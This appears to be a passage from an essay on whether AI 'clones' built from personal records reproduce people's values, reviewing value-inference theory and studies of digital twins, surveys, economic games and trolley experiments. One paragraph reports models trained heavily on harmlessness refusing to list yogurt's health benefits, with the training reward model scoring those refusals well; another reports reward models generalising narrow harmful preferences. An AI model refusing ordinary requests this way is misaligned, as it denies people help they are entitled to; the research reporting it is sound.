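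The blogger Scott Alexander applies this to concepts such as happiness, which he describes as a mix of correlated properties, including positive emotion and a sense of meaning. Two people who weigh these properties differently will agree that a healthy man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, and may never notice that they mean slightly different things by "happier". They disagree only about lives with an extreme amount of one property and little of the other. Alexander thinks moral theories follow the same pattern, but differ far more at the extremes than concepts of happiness do.

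*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects to the happiness example, arguing that positive emotion and meaning conflict throughout life, not just at the extremes, because the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity. If that is right, people constantly trade one for the other, and an observer could learn from their ordinary choices how much weight they give each. Alexander's argument works best for values that seldom conflict in ordinary life, but it also works for values that conflict often but unequally. Each time Ruth kept a secret, she gave up some good that telling would have done, but that good was always so small that the exact weight she gave secrecy never affected her choice.

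*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the same weakness in reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's responses. If every rejected response in the data is obviously bad, a reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. What it infers is "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), reviewing earlier work, warns that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee a model that behaves well in use.

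*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two measures of the same value, harmlessness, gave opposite results. Researchers trained language models to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. When they weighted harmlessness heavily, the models refused even to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals well, but a second harmlessness reward model, kept out of training, scored them badly. This is closer to the disagreement between Ruth and her clone about the bus than to the strength tests, where the winner of one test is at least still strong by the other.

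### Behaviour and values

Everyday choices don't settle what someone would do in a dilemma, and even a complete list of what they would do in every situation wouldn't settle what they value.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a machine built to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. They model the person as a reward function, which scores how much she wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

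Ruth's silence, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

- She values secrecy above everything and acts on it.
- She would like to tell but is too timid.
- She has no view about secrets and keeps quiet out of habit.
- She wants every secret to come out and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the last description, even though most people would dismiss it as absurd. Reversing both the wants and the planner changes the description very little, so the absurd version is about as simple as the sensible one. Some odd descriptions may be even simpler, because a planner that just repeats the behaviour needs no account of which actions are mistakes. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as an error, called normative assumptions, and that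 nobody can deduce these from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward function fits is solid, but they describe their results about simplicity as semi-formal, and those results depend on the computer language used to measure it. A critic could also object that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating laws from starting conditions, which they manage to do even though someone could describe the whole history of the universe as a list of events plus a law that those events happen. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people separate wants from errors in practice. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share the necessary assumptions. Ruth's friends, for example, would call her loyal and never consider the fourth description.

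Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would do. A clone with that knowledge would match Ruth's choice on the bus too, whichever description of her was true. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect clones to choose differently from people, but it does give reason to doubt that matching choices, however many, show matching values.

### Could a clone narrow it down?

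Some would say this difficulty is mostly theoretical, because in practice a developer doesn't consider every logically possible set of values. Human values may vary along only a few dimensions. If a handful of numbers, such as how much someone cares about loyalty, fairness or harm, determined most of their moral choices, a long record of everyday choices might be enough to identify all of those numbers. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues gives this objection a formal basis, since its divergence never grows when the set of rules a model could learn gets smaller.

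But the clone's rules for secrets vary along only one dimension, the weight w, and the divergence is still as large as it can be. Having few dimensions helps only if other parts of the record make up for what the choices about secrets don't cover. Suppose people who would keep a secret whatever the stakes would also keep any other promise whatever the stakes, and Ruth once turned down a job worth 300 to her because she had promised to look after her aunt. Her clone could then infer a weight above 300 for secrets and would no longer tell one when the stakes are 100. This inference requires evidence that the two weights are correlated in people like Ruth, and at least one high-stakes choice in her record.

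A base model might supply the evidence, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text about people, including what loyal people tend to do in a crisis. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives some support to the idea that language models link one moral preference to others. Reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of responses to prefer harmful advice in narrow fields, such as finance, medicine or home repairs, also came to prefer harmful answers to open-ended questions on general subjects. A harmless preference about politeness did not spread in the same way.

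The spread suggests that models can extend a value well beyond the examples that taught it. But the distinction between harmful and harmless is about as broad as moral distinctions get, while a decent person might either keep the inspector's secret or report him. The politeness result also shows that a model doesn't extend every preference. And a base model has learned about people in general. Suppose 70% of those who keep every small secret would report the bus. A clone with no other information would most often match its person by reporting it, but it would be wrong about Ruth. The next section describes experiments to test how far real clones fall back on default answers like this.

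Ruth's own words may be a better source of information, because choices alone hide people's reasons. A clone usually has access to both words and choices. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives the example of Reddit users who upvote the same post for different reasons, which makes their votes alone an unreliable guide to what they want. According to the paper, part of the remedy is to spell out the criteria behind the preferences. If Ruth once wrote "I would never break a confidence, whatever it cost", that sentence is evidence against a weight of 100 that no number of small secrets could provide. This is a serious objection to using the secrecy example, and it means that a clone built from interviews or letters is better placed than one built from choices alone.

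The sentence is only as reliable as Ruth's understanding of herself, and she may have been thinking of secrets about pregnancies and driving tests when she wrote it. Suppose the inspector confesses and, after a sleepless night, she reports him. The clone with a weight of 100 would predict this correctly, even though it contradicts what she always said about herself, while a clone that follows her sentence would keep the secret.

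Her exception has several possible explanations, and she would have acted the same way under each. Perhaps her weight was 300 all along and "never" was an exaggeration. If so, the clone is right about the bus but will differ from her on a secret worth 200. Perhaps she told because the passengers were children, and would have stayed silent if the 500 had been money. In that case, the clone has the wrong kind of rule and matched her on the bus by luck. Or perhaps she panicked, still believes she should have kept the secret, and would keep the next one.

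Asking Ruth afterwards would help, since regret is some evidence that she made a mistake. But she might talk herself into regret because the friend lost his job, or out of it because the newspapers praised her. She may also have had no settled answer before that night, which is a separate problem for anyone who wants to match her. To decide whether the exception reflected her values or was a mistake, a developer needs an assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann describe, such as that Ruth's values are whatever she endorses after calm reflection. On that assumption, if Ruth panicked and regrets giving away the secret, a faithful clone should keep it.

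## What a clone relies on when the person's data give no answer

Even if Ruth's record contained nothing about secrets that put lives at risk, her clone would have to do something when the bus inspector confessed. According to premise 3, it would rely partly on something other than her values. The base model supplies the rest, and researchers have begun to measure how much it contributes. Nearly all their evidence concerns surveys, personality and taste, not grave dilemmas.

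### How the record and the base model combine

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so in effect to each possible answer. With an empty persona, it might put 70% on refusing the implant for the nurse's brother and 30% on consenting. Adding to the prompt a letter in which the nurse wrote that she would rather lose her memories than her voice might raise consent to 80%, while adding a thousand of her messages about shift rotas might hardly move it from 30%.

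A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system then picks an answer. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable one. If refusal has a 70% probability, the nurse's clone will always refuse at that setting, and so will every other clone whose record has no bearing on the question.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's answers most on questions that resemble the training examples, but it can also change answers to very different questions, as with the harmful advice described earlier.

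Peng and colleagues describe the base model's tendencies as a prior, meaning what one would expect of a person before learning anything about them, which the record then updates. For an answer on a numerical scale, the standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates is

answer = w × (estimate from the record) + (1 − w) × (default answer)

where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²). Here τ is how widely people's answers usually vary around the default, and σ is how far off the record's estimate is likely to be. Suppose the nurse rates her support for a medical decision from 0 to 100, the default is 30, τ is 20, and her record points to 80. On withdrawing a ventilator, which she has discussed hundreds of times, σ might be 5. Then w is 0.94 and the clone answers 77. On the implant, σ might be 60, which makes w 0.1 and the answer 35.

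This is why the base model should have more influence as a question gets further from the data. Distance here means how uncertain the answer still is given the record, so an unusual question can be close to the data if a principle the nurse has often applied settles it. But a language model doesn't calculate this formula, and it may give the record more or less weight than it deserves.

Relying on the default can be reasonable. A forecaster who knew nothing relevant about the nurse would also guess what most people would do. The nurse herself might fall back on common norms in a situation she had never imagined, in which case the default would predict her answer well. But an answer of 35 mostly reflects people in general, or the base model, and her relatives could easily take it for hers.

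If the estimate from the person's record is correct, the clone's answer differs from the person's true answer by (1 − w) × (default answer − true answer). Clones should therefore match people worst when those people's values are far from the default, and clones of different people should err in the same direction whenever those people are on the same side of the default.

### What 500 answers add

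The largest test of how much a personal record contributes is the mega-study by Peng and colleagues. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 did. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy, political donations and sharing news. Each clone answered the same questions as the person it modeled. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning they publicly committed to them before collecting the data.

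Each clone was a copy of GPT-4.1 with the person's earlier answers in its prompt. More than half of those answers came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and whether the person would buy various products at given prices. For comparison, the researchers also ran GPT-4.1 with only the 14 demographic answers, and separately with no personal information.

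| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the clone's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A clone that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Clones given the full record scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but the default answer alone scored 0.105 higher. The remaining 0.014 is statistically significant but very small. The difference between clones given the full record and those given only demographics could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

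The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have clones that do the same. The full record helped more here, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation isn't zero without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the base model's answers varied with the version.

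A system can have high accuracy but weak correlation because people often give similar answers. If everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, a system that always answers 5 is never more than one point off, so its accuracy is at least 0.833 even though its answers are the same for every person.

Conversely, more data can make clones much better at ranking people while barely improving their accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Clones that know only the demographics might both answer 3, while clones with full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the clones with full records put the two people in the right order. On the real version of this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A ranking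 is useful to a company that wants to find its most likely customers, but it is less useful for the implant, because knowing that the nurse takes more risks than most people doesn't establish whether she would consent.

### The 88% figure

When the Twin-2K-500 dataset first appeared, clones of this kind had a raw accuracy of 72% on questions held out from their records, slightly lower than the raw score of 0.748 in the mega-study. Their reported relative accuracy was 88%, which is the clone's accuracy divided by the person's own accuracy on retest. The difference between 88% and 75% therefore doesn't show that accuracy fell once the questions were new.

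The raw scores don't measure the effect of novelty either, because the two sets of questions differ in how much people's answers vary and how well random guessing would score. The earlier clones also used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the held-out questions came from famous experiments that may have appeared in the base model's training text. To isolate novelty, a researcher would have to ask the same people questions that differ in how closely they resemble those people's records, ask each question again later, and score all the questions the same way.

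The new questions alone don't explain the weak correlations, which also appear in the predictions released with the original dataset. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used those predictions to reconstruct 12 of the dataset's experiments, each of which compares two groups who saw different versions of a task. Within each group, they checked whether the clones correctly predicted who would answer above or below the average. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice changes what people prefer, the clones reproduced the average effect quite well, but their correlation with individuals was 0.003.

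### Default, stereotype and textbook

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic distortions in the clones' answers and call the most basic one insufficient individuation. The clones' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a clone's answer was 0.175 of the scale away from the default answer and 0.252 away from its own target person's answer.

These figures make the clones look worse than they are. People are inconsistent, and the original dataset's figures imply that two answers from the same person differ by about 0.18 of the scale, so even an excellent clone would miss its target somewhat. Low variation can also result from good forecasting. If the best predictions that can be made from a record have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do, and a clone would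 have to add guesswork to vary as much as people do.

More seriously, the clones' answers often clustered around the wrong value. Their average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 outcomes. For example, one question asked for the highest level of education the participant's father had completed, which the demographic questions in the record don't cover. Nearly all the clones answered high school. The fathers' actual education varied widely and averaged the equivalent of 13.7 years of schooling.

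When clones departed from the default, they often moved towards a stereotype, which is the second distortion. Their answers were closer to those of clones given only demographics (0.132) than to the default or to the real people's answers. In a study of fees and surcharges, clones of liberals overstated liberals' support for government regulation. So a clone of a religious conservative might give the answer to a grave dilemma that the base model associates with religious conservatives, even if hundreds of the person's other answers suggest someone less typical.

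The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that clones were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The fourth is ideological. Compared with their target people, clones expressed more trust in others, more willingness to pay tax for everyone's health care, and more comfort with hiring algorithms. They also described targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy. Peng and colleagues suggest these views could come from the base model's training text, later training on human feedback, or its standing instructions, but they didn't test which.

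The fifth is hyper-rationality, meaning that clones knew more than their target people and made fewer of the usual errors of reasoning. One exception suggests that clones take some answers from published research. People often keep whichever option they get if they do nothing, which psychologists call a default effect (unrelated to default answers). The participants showed this effect in a new experiment on choosing a green energy plan, but not in a classic one on organ donation. Their clones showed a strong effect on organ donation, as the published literature would predict, and none on green energy.

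The base model had probably read about the organ donation experiment, and that seems to have outweighed anything in the records. The same could happen with famous moral dilemmas. A clone asked about a runaway trolley may give the most common answer in the literature, in which case its performance there would be a poor guide to how it would handle the nurse's implant.

### Fairness, trust and loyalty

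None of the 19 studies posed a grave moral dilemma, but some came close to moral questions. In a study of economic redistribution, about 1,160 people and their clones said how much the government should help the poor and whether they would pay more tax to improve health care. The correlations between the people's answers and their clones' answers were 0.62 and 0.61, about three times the average for the whole mega-study. The clones therefore ranked people unusually well on two questions with a clear moral side, which counts against any simple claim that clones fail most where values are involved.

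The record probably made these questions easy, since it included each person's political party and ideology. The correlations were about 0.30 for whether most people try to be fair and whether most people can be trusted, and only 0.13 for the father's education. This is roughly what we would expect if clones depend more on the base model as the record becomes less relevant, although the questions also differ in other ways.

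The clones' positions on redistribution were also more extreme than people's. A weighted average of a person's view and a fixed default can't produce this pattern. It looks more like stereotyping, with the base model giving too much weight to a political label.

In another study, 799 people judged strangers who had donated to political parties. Each read ten short descriptions and rated the donors on a nine-point scale. The table shows the ratings relative to those for someone who donates to neither party.

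| Donor | Rating by people | Rating by clones |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the participant's own party | +0.60 | −0.34 |
| Gives to both parties, without explanation | −0.80 | −0.11 |
| Gives to both so that his business can work with whoever wins | −1.52 | −0.76 |
| Gives to both to find common ground | −0.07 | +0.66 |

People rewarded loyalty to their own side and gave no credit for reaching across to the other, while clones did the reverse. Peng and colleagues offer two untested explanations: that training leads language models to discount conflict between groups, or that clones lack the emotions behind partisan hostility. If a person who values loyalty hands a decision to a clone like this, the clone may treat loyalty as a fault. Many readers will still prefer the clones' judgements, as many would prefer that Ruth's clone reported the bus.

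Clones matched people's average judgements more closely on other subjects, including the fairness of certain fees and of targeting advertisements by demographic group. Across all 164 outcomes, correlations were higher for questions about conflict and helping others, and lower for political questions and those with a socially desirable answer. This suggests that clones may do worse on grave dilemmas, since many of them have an answer that sounds better than what people would do.

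### People far from the default

The nurse's clone answered 35 on the implant when her true answer was 80. A colleague with an equally uninformative record but a true answer of 30 would have got an almost perfect match from the same base model. One would therefore expect clones to do worst for people with unusual values.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested the idea on personality. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the results with each person's real scores on five traits, each scored from 1 to 5, and with the same models' answers without any posts. The models were GPT-4 and three much smaller open models, all now old.

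The posts helped only in some cases. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error on openness to experience was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two of the smaller models had an error of 0.47 without the posts. The researchers also compared the models with random draws from the general population's scores, which had an error of 0.68. That baseline is easy to beat, because with normally distributed scores, drawing at random produces about 1.4 times the error of always guessing the average.

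GPT-4's overall error of 0.50 also combines very different results for different people. The error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The typical user in this dataset scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness, so a model that tends to describe everyone as open by default would do well on most users and badly on those far from that default.

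Di Cursi and colleagues then replaced the posts with each person's true trait scores. Only GPT-4 used these scores convincingly across the whole range, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The smaller models still tended to give answers closer to the average for people with very high or low scores. For those models, at least, the posts being a poor guide to personality was only part of the problem.

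The mega-study also found that clones were more accurate for people with moderate political and religious views. So the prediction has support on personality, and indirect support on political and religious views. But none of these researchers sorted people by how unusual their moral values were and then compared their clones on dilemmas. They also didn't check whether people with extreme scores change their own answers more often. If those people do, their clones' excess disagreement is smaller than it looks.

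Research on everyday choices suggests that how far clones pull people towards the average depends partly on what they know about the person. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of AI agents that choose on someone's behalf. In one, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed. It favoured the more popular page, but did so less when it had a description of the user. Neither choice was an error, since the user liked both pages, but hundreds of such choices would make people's tastes more alike.

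In the other study, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents based on GPT-5-mini chose from the same lists. Agents with no personal information picked much more popular items than the people did, while agents given a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked less popular ones. But the personalised agents' picks for any one person were more alike than the person's own picks, as measured by embeddings, which represent each item as a list of numbers so that similar items get similar numbers.

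One likely reason for the narrowing is that the agent always picks the person's most probable choice. If a woman chooses a comedy seven times out of ten, a clone that works this way would always choose a comedy. If she also breaks promises one time in ten, when the stakes are high enough, the clone might never break one.

Matz and colleagues also checked whether people with unusual tastes had agents that made unusual choices. Mostly they didn't. A personalised agent could be more distinctive than its owner, but in a different way. The exception was agents that had seen the person's earlier choices of the same kind, such as which films they had picked, especially when the agents selected all their items at once.

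### Errors that clones share

Mistakes about individuals cancel out in a large group only if some are too high and others too low. Clones built on one base model share its default, so their mistakes may not cancel. For example, a hospital ethics committee might send clones in place of its nine members, all of whom would vote to approve a treatment. If each clone had a 30% chance of voting the wrong way, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. If the clones always made the same mistake together, the majority would be wrong 30% of the time, and their unanimous vote would be little more informative than one clone's vote.

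The mega-study supports this prediction for survey answers, because the clones' averages were often wrong, and in consistent directions, such as too much trust in other people. The data that Wang and colleagues reanalysed include an extreme case. In an experiment based on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about how people choose between gambles, every clone gave the same answer whichever version of the task it saw, while real people's choices differed between the versions.

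A shifted average doesn't show that every clone errs in the same direction, though. For example, the clone of someone who already trusts everyone can't be more trusting than that person. The shared error also needn't be towards what is popular, since the personalised agents favoured obscure films. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would measure how strongly the errors of different people's clones correlate on each dilemma, and compare clones built on the same base model with clones built on different ones.

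### Newer models and richer data

Better models and better records might reduce these problems, but none of the alternatives to GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues tried did significantly better. These included GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ten million choices from psychology experiments, did worse. The most successful change was setting GPT-4.1's temperature to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

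Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The average error on differences between the parties fell from 44.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini to 23.3 with GPT-5.4, but the average correlation with individuals within each party rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. That correlation rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between two Llama models and fell slightly between two Qwen models. Newer models may therefore be improving faster at predicting people in general than at telling one person from another. That would improve the default answer but do little for the nurse unless she is typical. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may understate what a clone can do.

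More data didn't reliably help either. In the mega-study, a summary of about 13,000 characters worked roughly as well as the full record of 128,000. Di Cursi and colleagues found no steady improvement as they added more of a person's posts. When Wang and colleagues gave models richer descriptions of people, some models got better at predicting the differences between the parties and others got worse, although this comparison didn't measure how well they predicted individual answers.

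Part of the difficulty probably comes from the record rather than the base model. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction method, on the same records and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. A better method might extract more, but this suggests that 500 answers about personality, reasoning and shopping contain limited information about what someone will say on a new subject.

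Clones seem to do better when their data are relevant to the choice. They did best on redistribution, where the record included the person's politics, and agents preserved unusual tastes best when they had seen earlier choices of the same kind. Interviews and training on people's past behaviour also raised agreement in other experiments, which the next section describes. If relevance matters more than quantity, the nurse could improve her clone more by working through a dozen grave medical dilemmas for its record than by adding another ten years of messages. A choice like the implant would then be more like her data, and premise 3 would apply to it less strongly.

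## Whether agreement on stated views extends to choices with consequences

If the nurse worked through a dozen grave medical dilemmas for her clone's record, the record would contain what she says she would do. She might choose differently in a consulting room, with the surgeon waiting and her brother beside her. A clone that matched all her answers could then still get the implant decision wrong, because she had mispredicted her own choice.

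Most evidence so far compares what a clone says with what the person says. Park and colleagues also had their 1,052 participants make choices for real money, which makes it possible to compare how well each clone matches its person's statements with how well it matches their choices.

### Matching what people say

An AI conducted the two-hour interviews, which covered participants' life stories and views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything but the interview. Most of the clones ran on Claude Opus 5.5, with prompts that contained different information about the person. The researchers withheld from each clone the answer it had to predict, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

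| Method | Accuracy on the survey | Excess disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44.5 |
| Always giving the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 20.2 |
| Clone with a short self-description | 59.7% | 19.8 |
| Clone with demographics | 60.4% | 19.1 |
| Clone with other survey answers | 69.3% | 10.2 |
| Clone with the interview | 69.4% | 10.1 |
| Clone with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 6.7 |
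| Fine-tuned model with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 4.3 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0 |

A clone built only from a person's demographics hardly did better than a system that gives everyone the same answer. A clone built from both the interview and the surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between how closely that system matched a person's answers and how closely the person matched their own answers when retested.

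The fine-tuned model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, had an advantage over the other clones because it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. Its performance still depended on the personal record, since the same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%. A developer could not train a model this way for a dilemma that nobody has answered yet.

People often quote 85% for this study, but that figure comes from the 2024 version, which used an older model. Like the 88% figure for Twin-2K-500, it is relative to how accurately people reproduced their own answers when retested. By the same measure, clones given both the interview and the surveys reach about 92% in the current version. A relative score of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the most common answer reaches about 75% and random guessing 44%.

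The 6.7 points of excess disagreement also make the clones look slightly better than they are. The clones had survey answers from the same session as the answers they predicted, while the retest figure compares sessions two weeks apart. When Park and colleagues scored the same clones against the second session, the clones' accuracy fell to 70.7%, which raises the excess to 8.8 points.

Even so, these clones did much more than repeat default answers. Clones given only demographics agreed with a generic clone, which had no personal information, 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Clones given the interview and surveys agreed with the generic clone 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. This is the reverse of what the mega-study described earlier found, and it suggests that a rich and relevant record can outweigh the base model's defaults. Some of the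 improvement came from the interviews stating the answer to about one survey question in ten and giving a basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, the company that sells clones for market research, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Choices for real money

The games are standard in economics. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In the trust game, which participants played in both roles, one player sends money that grows in value, and the other decides how much to return. In the public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common pot. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. They get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the cooperator gets $2.

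Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the clone's choice and the person's. Lower is better for both kinds of error in this table.

| Measure | Same prediction for everyone | Clone with demographics | Clone with interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey accuracy | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
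| Personality error (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Game error (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The full record closed about half the gap between the first and last columns for personality, and none of it for the games. Clones with two hours of interview and hundreds of answers predicted people's choices no better than always predicting the average choice. The difference between 0.27 and 0.29 could easily be chance, so the extra data probably didn't make predictions worse on this measure.

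The researchers also correlated each person's five choices with their clone's. The average correlation was 0.56 for clones with demographic data and between 0.45 and 0.50 for those with survey answers, interviews or both. The drop was statistically significant for the clones that had survey answers.

### Why the games went badly

The clones' choices were closer than the participants' to whatever earns the most money, a form of the hyper-rationality mentioned earlier. The full record closed none of this gap (estimate −4%, 95% confidence interval −18% to 13%). People's tendency to describe themselves as better than they are would not explain the gap, because if participants had described themselves as more generous than they were, clones built from those descriptions would be too generous.

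Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake. The base model's training data could also be responsible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting pays $2 more whatever the other player does, and a model trained on many textbooks will have encountered that argument many times. Something similar happened in one of the study's experiments, in which people said how willing they would be to harm a stranger for money, with the stranger described either as "a man" or as a named person with a personality. In the original publication, people were more willing to harm the unnamed man. Park and colleagues' participants showed almost no difference, but clones built from demographics reproduced the published result. Clones built from interviews didn't, so a record can sometimes correct this kind of error,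 though it didn't in the games.

Noise also explains part of the result. Participants' own choices moved by 0.21 on average between sessions, and a single prediction for everyone had an error only 0.07 higher. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual. But noise doesn't explain why clones with more data had lower correlations.

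The record may also have contained nothing relevant. Someone can talk for two hours about childhood, work and politics without revealing how they would split $10 with a stranger. Choices in several of the games also depend on what a player expects the other to do, as well as on the player's values. A woman who would happily cooperate may defect in the prisoner's dilemma because she expects the stranger to defect, so a clone with exactly her values but different expectations could choose differently.

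Park and colleagues didn't test an unpaid version of the games, so their results can't separate the effect of real money from the other differences between games and survey questions. The stakes were also small, since participants knew that only one of the five games would count towards a bonus of at most $10. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma was worth 40 cents on average. The games are therefore weak evidence about high stakes. They are almost no evidence about novelty, because few choices are more familiar to social scientists. Clones might make quite different mistakes in an unfamiliar dilemma, because it would have no textbook solution.

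### What people say they would do

Psychologists have compared hypothetical and real moral choices with more at stake than a few dollars. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer would receive 20 electric shocks. They could spend up to £1 each time to weaken or prevent the shock, and would receive up to ten times whatever they kept. They then watched the volunteer's hand react on video. The volunteer was really an accomplice, and the videos were prerecorded.

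Participants who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep any money at all. The researchers also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected people to do less harm when the choice was real.

The size of this difference partly reflects the design. In the written version, people made one decision about the whole £20, while in the real one they made 20 small decisions, which may have made it easier to keep a little each time. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that the more detail they added to the hypothetical version, the closer people's answers came to real behaviour. Different people took part in the real and hypothetical versions of the first study, so it doesn't show whether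 someone's answer predicts their own conduct. The people who gave the most generous answers might still have been the most generous in practice.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, directly tested whether stated views carry over to choices with consequences. Students first rated ten imaginary dilemmas about harming one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that a very painful shock would reach the five mice in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation.

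Of those who read about the choice, 34% said they would leave the button alone, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did so. The ratings of the ten dilemmas also predicted the imagined choice better than the real one. Each extra point in favour of sacrificing one to save several multiplied the odds of pressing the imaginary button by 2.14, but the odds of pressing the real one by only 1.35, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The ratings did predict how students felt, as those who favoured the sacrifice had less doubt and discomfort about the real decision. If the nurse's clone resembles these ratings, it might be better at predicting how troubled she would be by a choice than at predicting which choice she would make.

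Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, and several psychologists objected. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. When they tested the difference itself, it wasn't significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the statistical point but reply that the study had too few people for this test. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of Trolleys*, argue that the data also provide no evidence that hypothetical judgments and real choices are unrelated. When they combined students' ratings of both options into a single score, it had a borderline association with the real choice, though Bostyn and Roets consider that score badly constructed.

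The mouse study has other weaknesses. The students who only read about the mice did so straight after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others waited at least a week, and that delay alone could weaken the link between their ratings and their choice. Students also said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Excluding the most sceptical didn't change the results, but the choice was only partly real for anyone who thought it was probably fake.

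### Better evidence of a link

Bostyn's group later ran a larger experiment with real shocks and with people in place of the mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. According to the abstract, their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions allow for a real link, so the bleakest reading of the mouse study, that there is none, now looks too strong.

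Participants then faced the same choice again, after watching the shocks they had chosen. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that the first choice did not predict the second. This could be true even though most people repeated their choice, because if four in five made the more popular choice each time, two unrelated choices would differ 32% of the time. A written dilemma usually leaves out what happened an hour earlier, so a clone answering it would miss any part of the person's decision that depends on that.

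In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered standard trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. Their earlier answers were statistically significant predictors of their new choices, though destroying a $1 bonus is far less serious than killing someone.

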